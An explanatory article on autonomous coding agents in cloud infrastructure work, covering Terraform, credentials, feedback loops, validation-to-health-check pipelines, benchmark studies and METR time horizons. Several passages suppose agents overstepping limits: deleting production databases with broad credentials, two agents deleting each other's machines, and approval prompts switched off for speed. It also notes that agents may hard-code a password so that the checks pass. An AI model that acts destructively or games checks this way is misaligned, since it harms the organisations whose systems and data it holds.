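# Autonomous coding agents in infrastructure work: feedback loops, productivity and the risks of cloud access

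## Infrastructure work, coding agents and the access they need

A coding agent is a language model that runs commands and edits files in a loop, choosing each step based on the results of the last. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex. Programmers use coding agents to write applications, and many organisations now also use them on infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks, databases and permissions that applications need to run.

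Most organisations rent at least some of their infrastructure from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Somebody still has to decide what to rent, set it up and keep it working. Provisioning means creating the resources, such as a server and the private network it sits on. Configuration sets how each resource behaves, for example who may connect to it and how much it logs. Deployment puts a new version of the application onto the servers, and migration moves a running system or its data somewhere else, perhaps to a newer database. In incident repair, an engineer finds out why the site is down and fixes it.

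DevOps engineers traditionally do this work (the word joins "development" and "operations"). *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the job as repetitive, including reading providers' documentation, debugging failures and checking that a set-up complies with the rules. But the work has spread well beyond specialists. Pulumi, which sells an infrastructure tool and an agent to go with it, surveyed 510 engineers for its *State of Agentic Infrastructure 2026* (2026). The largest group, 35%, worked on product or application teams, compared with 23% in DevOps. The survey also found that 82% put infrastructure changes into production, the live systems that customers use, at least once a week. This gives a sense of the pace, although a vendor's survey doesn't cover the whole industry.

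### Infrastructure as code

An engineer can create a server by clicking through the provider's website, by typing a command, or by writing a program. All three methods call the provider's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the provider's computers accept from other programs.

Infrastructure as code adds a layer on top. The engineer describes the servers, networks, databases and permissions in text files, and a tool works out which API calls will build them. Since the description is text, a team can review a change before making it, keep a history of versions, and build the same system twice. The most used tool is Terraform, from the IBM company HashiCorp. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, put its market share at 62%, citing the vendor Firefly. A small piece of Terraform looks like this:

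```hcl
resource "aws_subnet" "main" {
  vpc_id     = var.vpc_id
  cidr_block = "10.0.1.0/24"
}

resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  ami           = "ami-0abc1234"
  instance_type = "t3.micro"
  subnet_id     = aws_subnet.main.id
}
```

The first block defines a subnet, a section of a private network with its own range of addresses. The second defines a server. `ami` names the disk image it starts from, `instance_type` sets its size, and the last line places it in the subnet. The code doesn't specify the order of work, but Terraform infers from the reference in the last line that it must create the subnet before the server.

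Such files are short but easy to get wrong. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) lists four conditions that a correct configuration must meet at once: its syntax must be valid, it must match what the provider currently accepts, its references must be consistent with each other, and it must follow the organisation's policies. Terraform covers more than 1,000 types of AWS resource, each with its own attributes.

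The server is named "web" in the fragment above, but in AWS the same server has an identifier such as `i-abcd1234`. Terraform needs a state file to record the connection between the two. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes had no state file and used tags on the cloud resources instead, but not every resource supports tags. The state file also holds a copy of each resource's attributes and dependencies. If someone deletes both blocks from the fragment, Terraform can still use the state file to determine that the server must be destroyed before the subnet.

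By default, Terraform stores its state file on the computer that ran it. The file can contain passwords and other secrets, and people can lose it, so HashiCorp's *State* recommends that teams keep it in shared remote storage with access control. Losing the file doesn't harm anything that is running, but Terraform then has no record that a running server exists and proposes to build another on its next run.

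Engineers mostly work through three commands, which HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform* describes together:

- `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the state file and with what the provider reports, then lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. It changes nothing.
- `terraform apply` makes a fresh plan, shows it to the user, asks for confirmation and carries it out. The user can tell it to skip the question, which is how automated pipelines run it.
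- `terraform destroy` deletes every resource that the configuration manages. The effect is the same as removing every block from the files and then running apply.

If somebody else changes the system between the preview of a Terraform plan and the apply, the effect may differ from what the reviewer saw, so HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* advises checking the final plan again before applying it. HashiCorp intends the destroy command for temporary development environments, and its *terraform destroy command* notes that users will typically not want it for long-lived objects in production. The confirmation prompt includes the sentence "There is no undo", as shown in a Firefly walkthrough that deletes 35 resources.

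### Credentials, roles and environments

Terraform needs a credential to change anything in a cloud account. A credential is a key or token that lets its holder act there. When a call arrives, the cloud provider checks the credential and looks up what its holder may do. On AWS, a permission policy defines what an identity can do. One kind of identity is a user, which typically belongs to one person and can have a password or long-term keys. Another is a role, which isn't tied to one person, according to AWS's *IAM roles* (IAM stands for Identity and Access Management). A person or program assumes the role when needed and receives temporary credentials for that session. For example, a team could give a script a role that can create and restart servers but can't delete databases.

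The check covers only permission. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, point out that the provider sees the shared state of the system but not the context that connects a call to its purpose. A deletion request looks the same to the provider whether an engineer thought about it for a week or an agent made it as a guess.

Teams usually keep production separate from staging, a copy of it for testing, and often build both from the same Terraform files. A command's target may then depend on just one variable (HashiCorp's example for the plan command sets `env` to `prod`), on the selected workspace (Terraform's name for a separately tracked instance of a configuration), or on the credential loaded in the terminal. The same destroy command can therefore delete a test environment or the company's product. Keeping several environments consistent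 was the technical problem that Pulumi's respondents named most often, at 28%.

### Open and closed loops

Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In Anthropic's similar description of Claude Code, the model evaluates the request, calls a tool, receives the result, and repeats until it has finished. A coding agent's most powerful tool is the shell, the computer's command line. It lets the agent do anything its user could do by typing, so if the user's terminal holds a working AWS credential, the agent can use it too.

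Willison had an application on the hosting service Fly.io that shut down when nobody was using it and was slow to start again. Willison gave Claude Code a Fly.io key so that it could edit the Dockerfile, the recipe from which the host builds the application, then deploy the new version, measure the start-up time and try again without help. This made a closed feedback loop. If the agent had only been allowed to edit files, the loop would have been open, because Willison would have had to deploy each version, time its start-up and type the result back before the agent could suggest another change.

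A closed loop lets an agent make more guesses, but doesn't make each guess better. If a person comes back every half hour to deploy and report, the agent gets sixteen attempts in a working day. Those sixteen attempts would take about half an hour if the agent could deploy by itself in, say, two minutes. Willison calls coding agents "brute force tools" for this reason, and thinks they do best on problems where success is easy to recognise but takes a lot of tedious trial and error to reach.

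There are positions in between. Claude Code's default, when Willison wrote, was to ask for approval before almost every command. Willison found that this made it much less effective, and that turning the questions off was both dangerous and the key to the most productive results. On Fly.io the danger was small. The key worked only inside an organisation that Willison had set up for the experiment, with a budget of $5. (The findings, by Willison's account, were not useful enough to write up.)

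### How infrastructure differs from application code

Ordinary programming suits the closed loop well. An agent rewrites a function, runs the tests on a laptop, reads the error message and tries again. If a change breaks something, the agent can restore the previous version from the repository, which holds the project's files and their history. Little of this carries over intact to infrastructure, because the tests are slower and cost money, the real state of the system lies outside the repository, and some actions cannot be undone.

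The surest way to test whether a configuration builds a working network is to build the network, and the provider charges for that. Terraform's own tests create real infrastructure by default, HashiCorp explains, though authors can limit them to the plan stage. Google Cloud's *Best practices for testing* ranks methods by cost, run time and depth, which all rise together, and recommends starting with the cheap ones. These methods, such as syntax checks, reveal the least because they deploy nothing.

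Infrastructure code often has few tests to run. For *SWE-InfraBench*, Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues (2026) collected infrastructure code at AWS to test language models. They found that most open-source projects lacked comprehensive tests, and they had to write tests for every task. They also chose a tool whose output they could test without deploying it, because deployment can take a lot of time and resources.

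Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues argued in June 2025 that cloud work suits agents, partly because its outcome is easier to validate than that of ordinary code. By October, an overlapping team (Yang, Guan and colleagues) was arguing that infrastructure changes can't be tested safely on live systems, so agents get much weaker feedback than they do in programming. Both claims seem right, but they apply to different checks. An agent can query AWS and find out at once whether a server of the right size exists. To find out whether a new firewall rule cuts off the payment system, it has to test the rule on that system or a faithful copy of it.

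The second difference is that an agent can learn less about infrastructure by reading its code. An application's behaviour mostly follows from its code, but Yang, Guan and colleagues describe three versions of infrastructure that drift apart: the configuration files, the state file, and what is actually running in the cloud. In interviews at a major cloud provider, they learned that engineers fix outages by hand because that is faster, try out settings in the web console, or switch on extra logging while hunting for a bug, without copying the changes back into the files. The next apply may then reverse an emergency fix. Resources created entirely outside Terraform do not appear in its plans. Drift can even begin when a resource is created. *RIVA* (2026) describes bugs and provider inconsistencies that leave a resource with wrong or missing attributes and produce no error message.

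The cloud also changes while an agent is working on it, because other people and agents use the same account. Li and colleagues give the example of two agents working on one virtual machine (a rented server that shares its hardware with others). Agent A is trying to delete the machine permanently, while agent B is trying to replace it by deleting it and creating a new one. If B deletes the machine first, A's deletion fails because the machine is already gone. B then creates the replacement, and A, which is still retrying, deletes it. Neither agent is told what the other is trying to do. The provider returns only an error, which arrives late and could just as well be caused by out-of-date information, a hidden dependency or an exhausted quota.

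Deleted infrastructure can be harder to restore than deleted code. Git, the usual system for keeping versions of code, can restore a deleted file in a second. Terraform can rebuild a deleted database from its configuration files, but the new database will be empty because those files never contained the customers' records. The records are lost unless a backup survived the deletion.

A change that sounds harmless can also delete a resource. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues asked agents to change an Azure virtual machine from "standard" to "spot", which Azure can only do by destroying the machine and creating another. The agents that worked without Terraform had to save an image of the old machine first, and they failed at that step, though these were early prototypes on GPT-4-era models and current agents are far more capable. The Terraform agent did better because it had to edit only one attribute,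 and Terraform handled the teardown and rebuilding. This convenience also means that a one-word edit can delete a server. Terraform's plan shows the replacement, but that only helps if whoever approves the change reads it.

Teams have reason to give agents more access because tests are expensive and the state of the infrastructure lies outside the repository. If cheap tests reveal little, an agent learns more by deploying, and if the files do not match the cloud, it has to query the cloud. The industry is moving towards more access. *Terraform advances infrastructure lifecycle management for the agentic era* (Chen, 2026) announces features for agents, which IBM already regards as active participants in running infrastructure. In Pulumi's survey, 19% of respondents let agents change production autonomously and another 62% let them change it with approval.

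Irreversible actions are a reason to limit an agent's access. A credential that lets an agent create a database, see that a setting is wrong and replace it will usually also let it delete a database, and in production that could be the one holding customer data. Willison could let an agent check and correct its own work because the worst outcome cost $5. For most infrastructure, the access an agent needs to do this also lets it destroy the system, so organisations need to work out how much of the benefit they can get without exposing themselves to that loss.

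## How an agent acts, reads results and retries on infrastructure code

An agent can find many of the mistakes in its infrastructure code without touching a live system, and some of them without a cloud account. Engineers usually order the checks from least to most demanding in time and resources: validation, plan, policy check, trial deployment and health check. When a check fails, the agent reads the message, edits the files and starts again from validation, because fixing one problem can cause another.

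Suppose an agent has to create a PostgreSQL database that only the application server may reach. The project already defines the network, a subnet called `main`, and a security group called `app` for the application server. (A security group is a set of firewall rules that AWS attaches to a resource.) The agent adds the following:

```hcl
variable "db_password" {}

resource "aws_security_group" "db" {
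  vpc_id = var.vpc_id
  ingress {
    from_port   = 3306
    to_port     = 3306
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
}

resource "aws_db_subnet_group" "db" {
  subnet_ids = [aws_subnet.main.id]
}

resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  engine                 = "postgres"
  instance_class         = "db.t3.micro"
  allocated_storage      = 20
  username               = "app"
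  password               = var.db_password
  db_subnet_group_name   = aws_db_subnet_group.db.name
  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.db.id]
  public_access          = false
}
```

This looks reasonable, but each of the five checks exposes a different mistake in it.

### Checks before deployment

`terraform validate` compares the files with the provider's schema, which lists every resource type and the arguments it accepts. It finds broken syntax, missing required arguments and arguments that don't exist. Here it rejects `public_access`, which should be `publicly_accessible`, with the message that the argument "is not expected here". Models often make this kind of error. When Tarasova and colleagues sorted the failures of 20 models on AWS infrastructure code, 40–85% were syntax errors, mostly caused by using a property incorrectly.

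Somewhat newer models still fail validation fairly often on a first draft. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had seven models each write 510 configurations covering 17 AWS scenarios. GPT-5.4's configurations passed validation 85.3% of the time, Claude Opus 4's 80.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 78.6%.

The next check, `terraform plan`, also needs a value for every variable. If it succeeds, the agent can compare the proposed changes with the task. In the example, the plan fails because the draft declares `db_password` but nothing supplies its value. The same omission caused 346 of the 413 plan failures that Vargas and colleagues recorded. Showing the models a well-made sample configuration made the omission more common. GPT-5.4 passed the plan check 133 times out of 255 with the sample, down from 185 without it, because the sample's modular style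 led the model to declare more variables without values.

A missing password is a minor mistake, since teams normally keep passwords outside the configuration and pass them in when Terraform runs. But an agent can repair it badly by writing a default password into the file, where everyone with access to the repository can read it. Validation and plan will then both succeed.

The policy check tests the plan, or the files themselves, against written rules. Teams often write these rules in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, or use a scanner such as Checkov, which comes with ready-made security rules. The draft's firewall rule admits every address (`0.0.0.0/0`). Terraform and AWS would accept that, but it breaks a policy rule that databases may accept connections only from named security groups. The check returns the name of the broken rule, and the agent replaces the address range with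 `security_groups = [aws_security_group.app.id]`. Rules can cover more than security. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) describes a system that also checks the planned cost against a list of prices. A policy check finds only problems that someone has written a rule for.

### Trial deployment and health check

For a trial deployment, the agent runs `terraform apply` in a sandbox account, a separate cloud account that holds nothing of value. AWS rejects the subnet group because a database's subnets must cover at least two availability zones (separate groups of data centres within a region), and the draft lists only one subnet. The earlier checks missed this because AWS enforces the requirement itself and the provider's schema doesn't include it.

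Infrastructure code written by models often passes syntax checks but fails to deploy. It can refer to a disk image that AWS has retired, for example, or to a service that a region doesn't offer. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 153 scenarios and deployed the resulting templates in a real AWS sandbox account. Of the templates that passed the syntax checks, 42.7% failed to deploy.

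Zhang and colleagues used CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code tool, because it groups everything a template creates into a "stack" that one command can delete. Terraform has no automatic rollback, so if an apply fails halfway, the resources it has already created stay in the account, and someone has to delete them to get back to a clean starting point.

Cleanup can fail too. By default, Terraform takes a final snapshot of an AWS database before deleting it, but the draft doesn't name the snapshot, so `terraform destroy` would stop with an error. The usual fix is to add `skip_final_snapshot = true`, which is harmless in a sandbox. But if that line stays in the files and the team then uses them for production, a later destroy will delete the database without taking a final snapshot.

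Once the agent has added a second subnet, the deployment succeeds and AWS reports that the database is available. The health check, which tests whether the system works, then tries to connect to the database from the application server, but the connection times out. The firewall rule opens port 3306, which MySQL uses, but the database runs PostgreSQL, which listens on 5432. The timeout doesn't identify the cause, since a wrong route or a stopped database would produce the same message. The agent has to look up the firewall rule and the database's port and compare them.

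A complete health check also tries to connect from another machine and confirms that the connection fails. An agent that tests only the application server's connection would also pass a database open to the whole network.

Agents tend to be weaker on requirements that don't show up immediately. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 combinations of coding agent and model on 12 operations tasks, such as setting up a storage cluster or recovering a crashed machine. The agents passed 91.5% of tests of whether the system worked straight away, 80.9% of tests of whether it still worked after a restart, and 38.9% of tests of whether they had cleaned up after themselves. The tasks ran on CloudLab, a research testbed, and used no managed cloud services. *InfraBench* hid its test scripts from the agents, so each agent had to decide what to check, as it usually would in a real job.

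The last two checks generally take longest and need the most access. The times here are rough:

| Check | Usual time | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Seconds | The files and the provider's plugin, but no credential |
| Plan | Seconds to minutes, depending on the size of the system | The state file, the variables' values and usually a credential that can read the account |
| Policy check | Seconds | The plan or the files, and the rules |
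| Trial deployment | Minutes, and often ten or more for a database | A credential that can create and delete resources |
| Health check | Seconds for one connection, much longer for a test under load | A way into the private network, and often permission to read logs and restart services |

An emulator can reduce the cloud access an agent needs in the middle of the loop. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) replaced AWS with LocalStack, a program that imitates most AWS services on a local computer. They no longer had to manage AWS accounts for their tests, and a mistake could not create a real resource. But an emulator catches only the errors its makers have reproduced. To find other errors, the agent or a person has to run `apply` against the real cloud, and organisations differ on who may do that.

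### How much retries help

*Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation* (Palavalli and Santolucito, 2024) describes an early test of the loop that checked code only with a linter, a program that finds errors in code without running it. GPT-4o wrote 165 CloudFormation templates and received the linter's messages on each one over ten rounds of revision. The number of errors fell quickly at first and flattened after about five rounds. GPT-4o couldn't fix some errors, and an attempt to fix one sometimes produced several new ones.

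The plateau at five rounds doesn't always occur. Zhang and colleagues added live deployment to the loop and tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. On average, the models produced a deployable template 24.6% of the time at the first attempt, 51.6% within five, 70.7% within ten and 74.8% within fifteen. The gains continued for longer partly because a template had to pass three checks, with up to six attempts allowed for each. Results also varied greatly by model. Claude 3.5 went from 30.2% to 95.5%, while GPT-4o went from 22.7% to 55.2% and gained almost nothing after the tenth attempt.

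Claude 3.5 also needed fewer attempts to reach a deployable template when it had the whole conversation, averaging 4.55 compared with 5.41 when it had only the latest template and error. Without the full conversation, models often reintroduced errors they had already fixed.

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that every model passed 90% deployment success within 25 attempts, but the models had help from a cloud engineer who could see the reference solution. The engineer gave instructions such as which address range to add to a network. Successful deployment also didn't mean that a template met the task's requirements. In a sample of 51 scenarios, an average of only 25.2% of the models' final templates contained all the required resources and settings.

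Most research on Terraform uses IaC-Eval, a benchmark that Kon and colleagues published in 2024. Each of its 458 tasks has an English description, a reference solution and a Rego policy. The policy tests whether the configuration contains what the description asked for, so it measures task success more than compliance with a company's rules. GPT-4 passed 19.36% of the tasks, compared with 86.6% on a benchmark of ordinary Python programming. Some of the difficulty came from faults in the benchmark. When Nekrasov and colleagues ran the reference solutions, only 59% got through the plan stage.

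Jouini corrected and updated part of the benchmark to make IaC-Eval v2, which has 186 tasks, and recorded the stage at which each attempt failed. A configuration had to pass validation, then plan, then the policy check. Nothing was deployed. The table shows how many of the 186 tasks ended in each way:

| Set-up | Failed validation | Failed plan | Failed policy check | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
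| GPT-4o alone | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 (41.4%) |
| GPT-4o with documentation lookup | 27 | 19 | 9 | 131 (70.4%) |
| The same, with up to three retries | 8 | 7 | 14 | 157 (84.4%) |
| The same, with the policy text shown | 1 | 9 | 3 | 173 (93.0%) |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 (62.4%) |

Retries rarely worked if they didn't work quickly. GPT-4o passed 83% of the tasks within two attempts and used all four allowed attempts on 16%. The average time per task, including the model's own work, rose from 60 to 98 seconds.

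A configuration that fails validation never reaches the policy check. Retries got more configurations to that check (171, up from 140), so policy failures rose from 9 to 14. Jouini calls this rise "failure promotion". The two models working alone show the same pattern. GPT-5.4 had fewer validation failures than GPT-4o (28 against 76) but more policy failures (28 against 18).

Those 14 policy failures mostly came from missing information. When Jouini added the policy text to the prompt, GPT-4o passed 11 of the 14 tasks. In these tasks, the policy required a particular label, such as a storage bucket named "example", that the description didn't mention and the model couldn't have guessed. The other three involved faults in the benchmark's own policies.

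In this experiment the policy was in effect the answer key, so Jouini treats 93.0% as a diagnostic result and not as evidence of how a deployed system would score. Companies can still apply the finding, because they can usually show an agent their rules. If a company requires every database to carry a cost-centre tag, the agent will do better if it can read that rule before it starts.

*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested three newer models on repairing 50 Terraform files, each with a security fault, and allowed up to two retries with feedback from Checkov. A repair counted only if it removed the fault and introduced no new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 17 files at the first attempt, 28 more at the second and one more at the third, or 92% in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 68% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 70%. Across the whole test, which also included 20 files for another tool, Opus took about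 15 seconds per file and cost about five cents per successful fix.

One file described a server with an unencrypted disk. Sonnet's first repair removed the server's public address, a plausible security improvement that left the disk unencrypted. Checkov reported the same fault again, and Sonnet's second attempt encrypted the disk. Retries could also do damage, as Sonnet failed with the loop on three files where it had succeeded with a single plain request. Chauhan used the same scanner to guide and score the repairs, and *TerraProbe* (2026) warns against accepting a repair only because a scanner no longer reports the fault.

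The strongest models of late 2026 are better than all the models in these studies and would probably pass more of the tasks at the first attempt. If failure promotion continues, fewer of their remaining errors will be invented arguments and more will be like the port number in the database example, which an agent can find only by deploying the system and testing it.

### What an error message leaves out

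An error message usually identifies the mistake but often omits the correction. The message about `public_access` rules out that name without giving the correct one. A model that can recall the AWS schema will correct the name at once, but otherwise it can only guess again, and each wrong guess produces the same error. When Jouini gave a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, up to three retries, invented arguments still caused 27 of its 69 remaining failures, compared with 2 of 29 for GPT-4o.

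Error messages vary in how much information they contain. The AWS error about the subnet group includes the requirement (two zones), so the agent can act on it directly, whereas the timeout contains almost no information. Tarasova and colleagues measured the effect of detail by giving models a second attempt with either a brief message or the full test output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 34% of the tasks in one attempt, 44% after a brief message and 64% after the full output. As they point out, these results probably overstate the benefit of detail in real work, because the full output often contained the value that the test expected, and a model could copy it.

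Documentation lookup supplies the correct names and formats that error messages omit. In Jouini's set-up, letting the model request pages of the provider's documentation while it wrote raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 41.4% to 70.4%, mostly by reducing validation failures. Adding retries afterwards produced a smaller gain. Qwen passed 45.7% of the tasks when it could search as it wrote, compared with 32.8% when the system fetched pages in advance. An agent may discover that a database needs a subnet group only after it starts writing the code, and searching as it goes lets it look that up.

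The benefit is less consistent in other studies. Tarasova and colleagues found that adding AWS documentation to the full test output raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 56% to 65% but cut GPT-4.1's from 48% to 26%. *TerraRepair and Tool-Grounded IaC Repair* (2026), a blog post about a study of security repairs, ranks schema lookup above scanner feedback. But Opus 4.6 did very well in Chauhan's test with scanner feedback and no lookup, perhaps because a stronger model already knows more of the schema.

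Nekrasov and colleagues studied how to organise the documentation. They began with ordinary text search, then built a knowledge graph, a network that records which resources refer to which others, so that a search for a database would also find its subnet group. On their corrected version of IaC-Eval, the share of tasks that passed every check rose from 27.1% without documentation to 62.6% with the best method. Technical validity rose further, to 75.3%, but the match with what the user had asked for stopped improving. This makes sense because the provider's documentation lists the arguments a database accepts, but not who should be able to reach a particular user's database.

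Some constraints appear only in error messages, not in the documentation. To collect them, Jouini had GPT-5.4 read the errors from a set of practice tasks and write instructions for Qwen. One rule was that passwords for an AWS caching service must have between 16 and 128 characters. With these instructions, Qwen's single-attempt pass rate rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. An agent uses up an attempt when it first meets an error, but a team can write down the lesson so that later runs avoid it.

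A developer can also train a model on the results of the checks, as Jana, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *TerraFormer*, did. They first collected Terraform files from public repositories and had a language model repair the broken ones in a loop of up to five rounds. This produced about 152,000 verified examples, on which they trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. They then had the model write new configurations and rewarded it according to how far each one got:

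- 0 if it failed validation
- 0.5 if it passed validation but failed the plan
- 1 plus the fraction of policy rules that it satisfied, if it passed the plan

The partial credit gives a weak model something to learn from even when it never completes a task. On the original IaC-Eval, the model passed 15.5% of tasks before any training, 24.2% after training on the examples and 31.4% after the reward stage, compared with 35.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. During the evaluation, it had one attempt at each task and received no error messages.

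Jana and colleagues rewarded the model for passing checks up to and including the policy check. They left out real deployment because they considered it too slow and it would have required cloud credentials. A model trained this way gets plenty of practice with errors like `public_access` but no feedback on a missing availability zone or a wrong port. To find these errors, the agent still has to deploy the database and try to connect.

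## Why feedback lets agents finish larger tasks, and which errors it misses

Setting up a single database, as in the example above, is a small job, but moving an application to a new network can take dozens of steps, and one wrong step may break the application. Simple arithmetic shows why feedback matters more as tasks get longer, and why retries eventually stop helping.

### How small errors add up

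If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and mistakes in different steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 40-step task without a mistake only about 13% of the time (0.95^40).

Now let the agent run checks and retry. The checks notice a failed step with probability d. The agent then has up to k retries, each of which repairs the step with probability r. All k retries fail with probability (1 − r)^k, so at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − r)^k. The step ends up right if the agent got it right at first, or if it got it wrong, a check noticed and a retry worked. The new success rate per step, q, is therefore:

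```
q = p + (1 − p) × d × [1 − (1 − r)^k]
```

The whole task succeeds with probability q^n. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.95, r is 0.8 and k is 3. The retries then repair 99.2% of the errors that the checks detect. If the checks detect 90% of errors, q is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.992, or 0.9946, and the agent completes all 40 steps 81% of the time. If they detect only half, q is 0.9748 and the agent succeeds 36% of the time.

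| Errors that the checks notice | Task correct, one retry | Task correct, three retries | Task correct, unlimited retries | Every check passes, three retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | 82% | 99% |
| 100% | 67% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Unless the checks detect every error, unlimited retries are barely better than three, because almost all the errors that remain after three retries are ones that no check detected. A step ends up with an undetected error with probability (1 − p) × (1 − d), and retrying can't change that. The probability of completing the whole task correctly therefore can't exceed [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]^n.

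Better checks can improve an agent's results as much as a better model can. If checks detect half of an agent's errors and the agent always repairs those, it does as well as an unchecked agent that makes half as many errors. Without feedback, the agent in the example has an even chance of finishing a task of 13 or 14 steps. With checks that detect half of its errors, it has the same chance of finishing a task of 27 steps, and with checks that detect 90%, a task of 129 steps.

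The last column of the table shows what a person supervising the agent would see. When the checks detect half of the errors, every check passes at the end of 99% of tasks, but only 36% of the tasks are correct. Passing every check is therefore weak evidence that a task is correct, unless the person knows which errors the checks can detect.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every retry the same chance of success, but real retries aren't independent. In Jouini's experiment, they mostly worked quickly or not at all. Suppose the agent can repair 80% of noticed errors at the first retry and can never repair the rest, perhaps because it doesn't know which tag the company requires. The second and third retries then add nothing, and the chance of success with 90% detection falls from 81% to 57%. These failures are at least visible because the agent runs out of retries, and a person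 can then supply the missing fact.

Steps also differ in difficulty. If an agent gets every step right in half of its 40-step tasks, and gets each step right 90% of the time in the other half, its average is still 95% per step, but it completes 51% of its tasks instead of 13%. It finishes all of the easy tasks and about one in seventy of the hard ones.

Real tasks show a similar split. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran GPT-5 repeatedly on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step were equally hard, tasks of similar length would have had similar success rates. The formula therefore helps explain why checks matter, but it is a poor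 way to predict whether an agent will complete a particular task.

The formula makes two other assumptions that matter for infrastructure. The first is that a check detects a mistake at the step where it happened. The wrong port in the database example broke this assumption because it wasn't detected until the health check. The second is that a repair doesn't affect the other steps, which is often untrue.

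### What METR's time horizons show

METR measures how large a task an agent can finish by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes in 50% of attempts. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, fits a curve relating the chance of success to human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an agent can do rather than how long it can run. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

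In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so the growth between them isn't exactly 27-fold.

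*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, attributes the increase mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This fits the formula, in which reliability raises p and adapting to mistakes raises r. But METR runs its models with tools in a loop, so its horizons measure the combined effect of the model and the feedback.

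The trend is more certain than any single horizon. Even after an expansion that METR (2026) described in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks in its earlier set took a person eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

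The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so models progressed much more easily from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. If models had a fixed success rate per step, difficulty would have risen steadily over the whole range.

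How much of this carries over to infrastructure depends on the job. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Some infrastructure work looks like that. METR's picture of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, much as the database agent went from a wrong argument to a missing zone to a wrong port. An agent with a long horizon will probably do well at getting a complicated Terraform configuration to deploy in a sandbox account. (Creating a thousand similar storage buckets wouldn't count as a long task, because METR excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces.)

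Much other infrastructure work depends on knowledge that isn't in the files, such as why a firewall rule exists or which team still uses an old server. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer with little context. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it scored the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew similarly across domains but differed greatly in length, so an infrastructure horizon can't be inferred from the software one.

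The November update included tasks that call for judgment, and models were weaker on them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding how much spare capacity a hospital's booking system needs is more like designing those tests than like fixing a configuration until it deploys.

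Some evidence also comes from real work, though again not from infrastructure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of AI time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI capability, not from METR's own measurements of those models, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a gap this large is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

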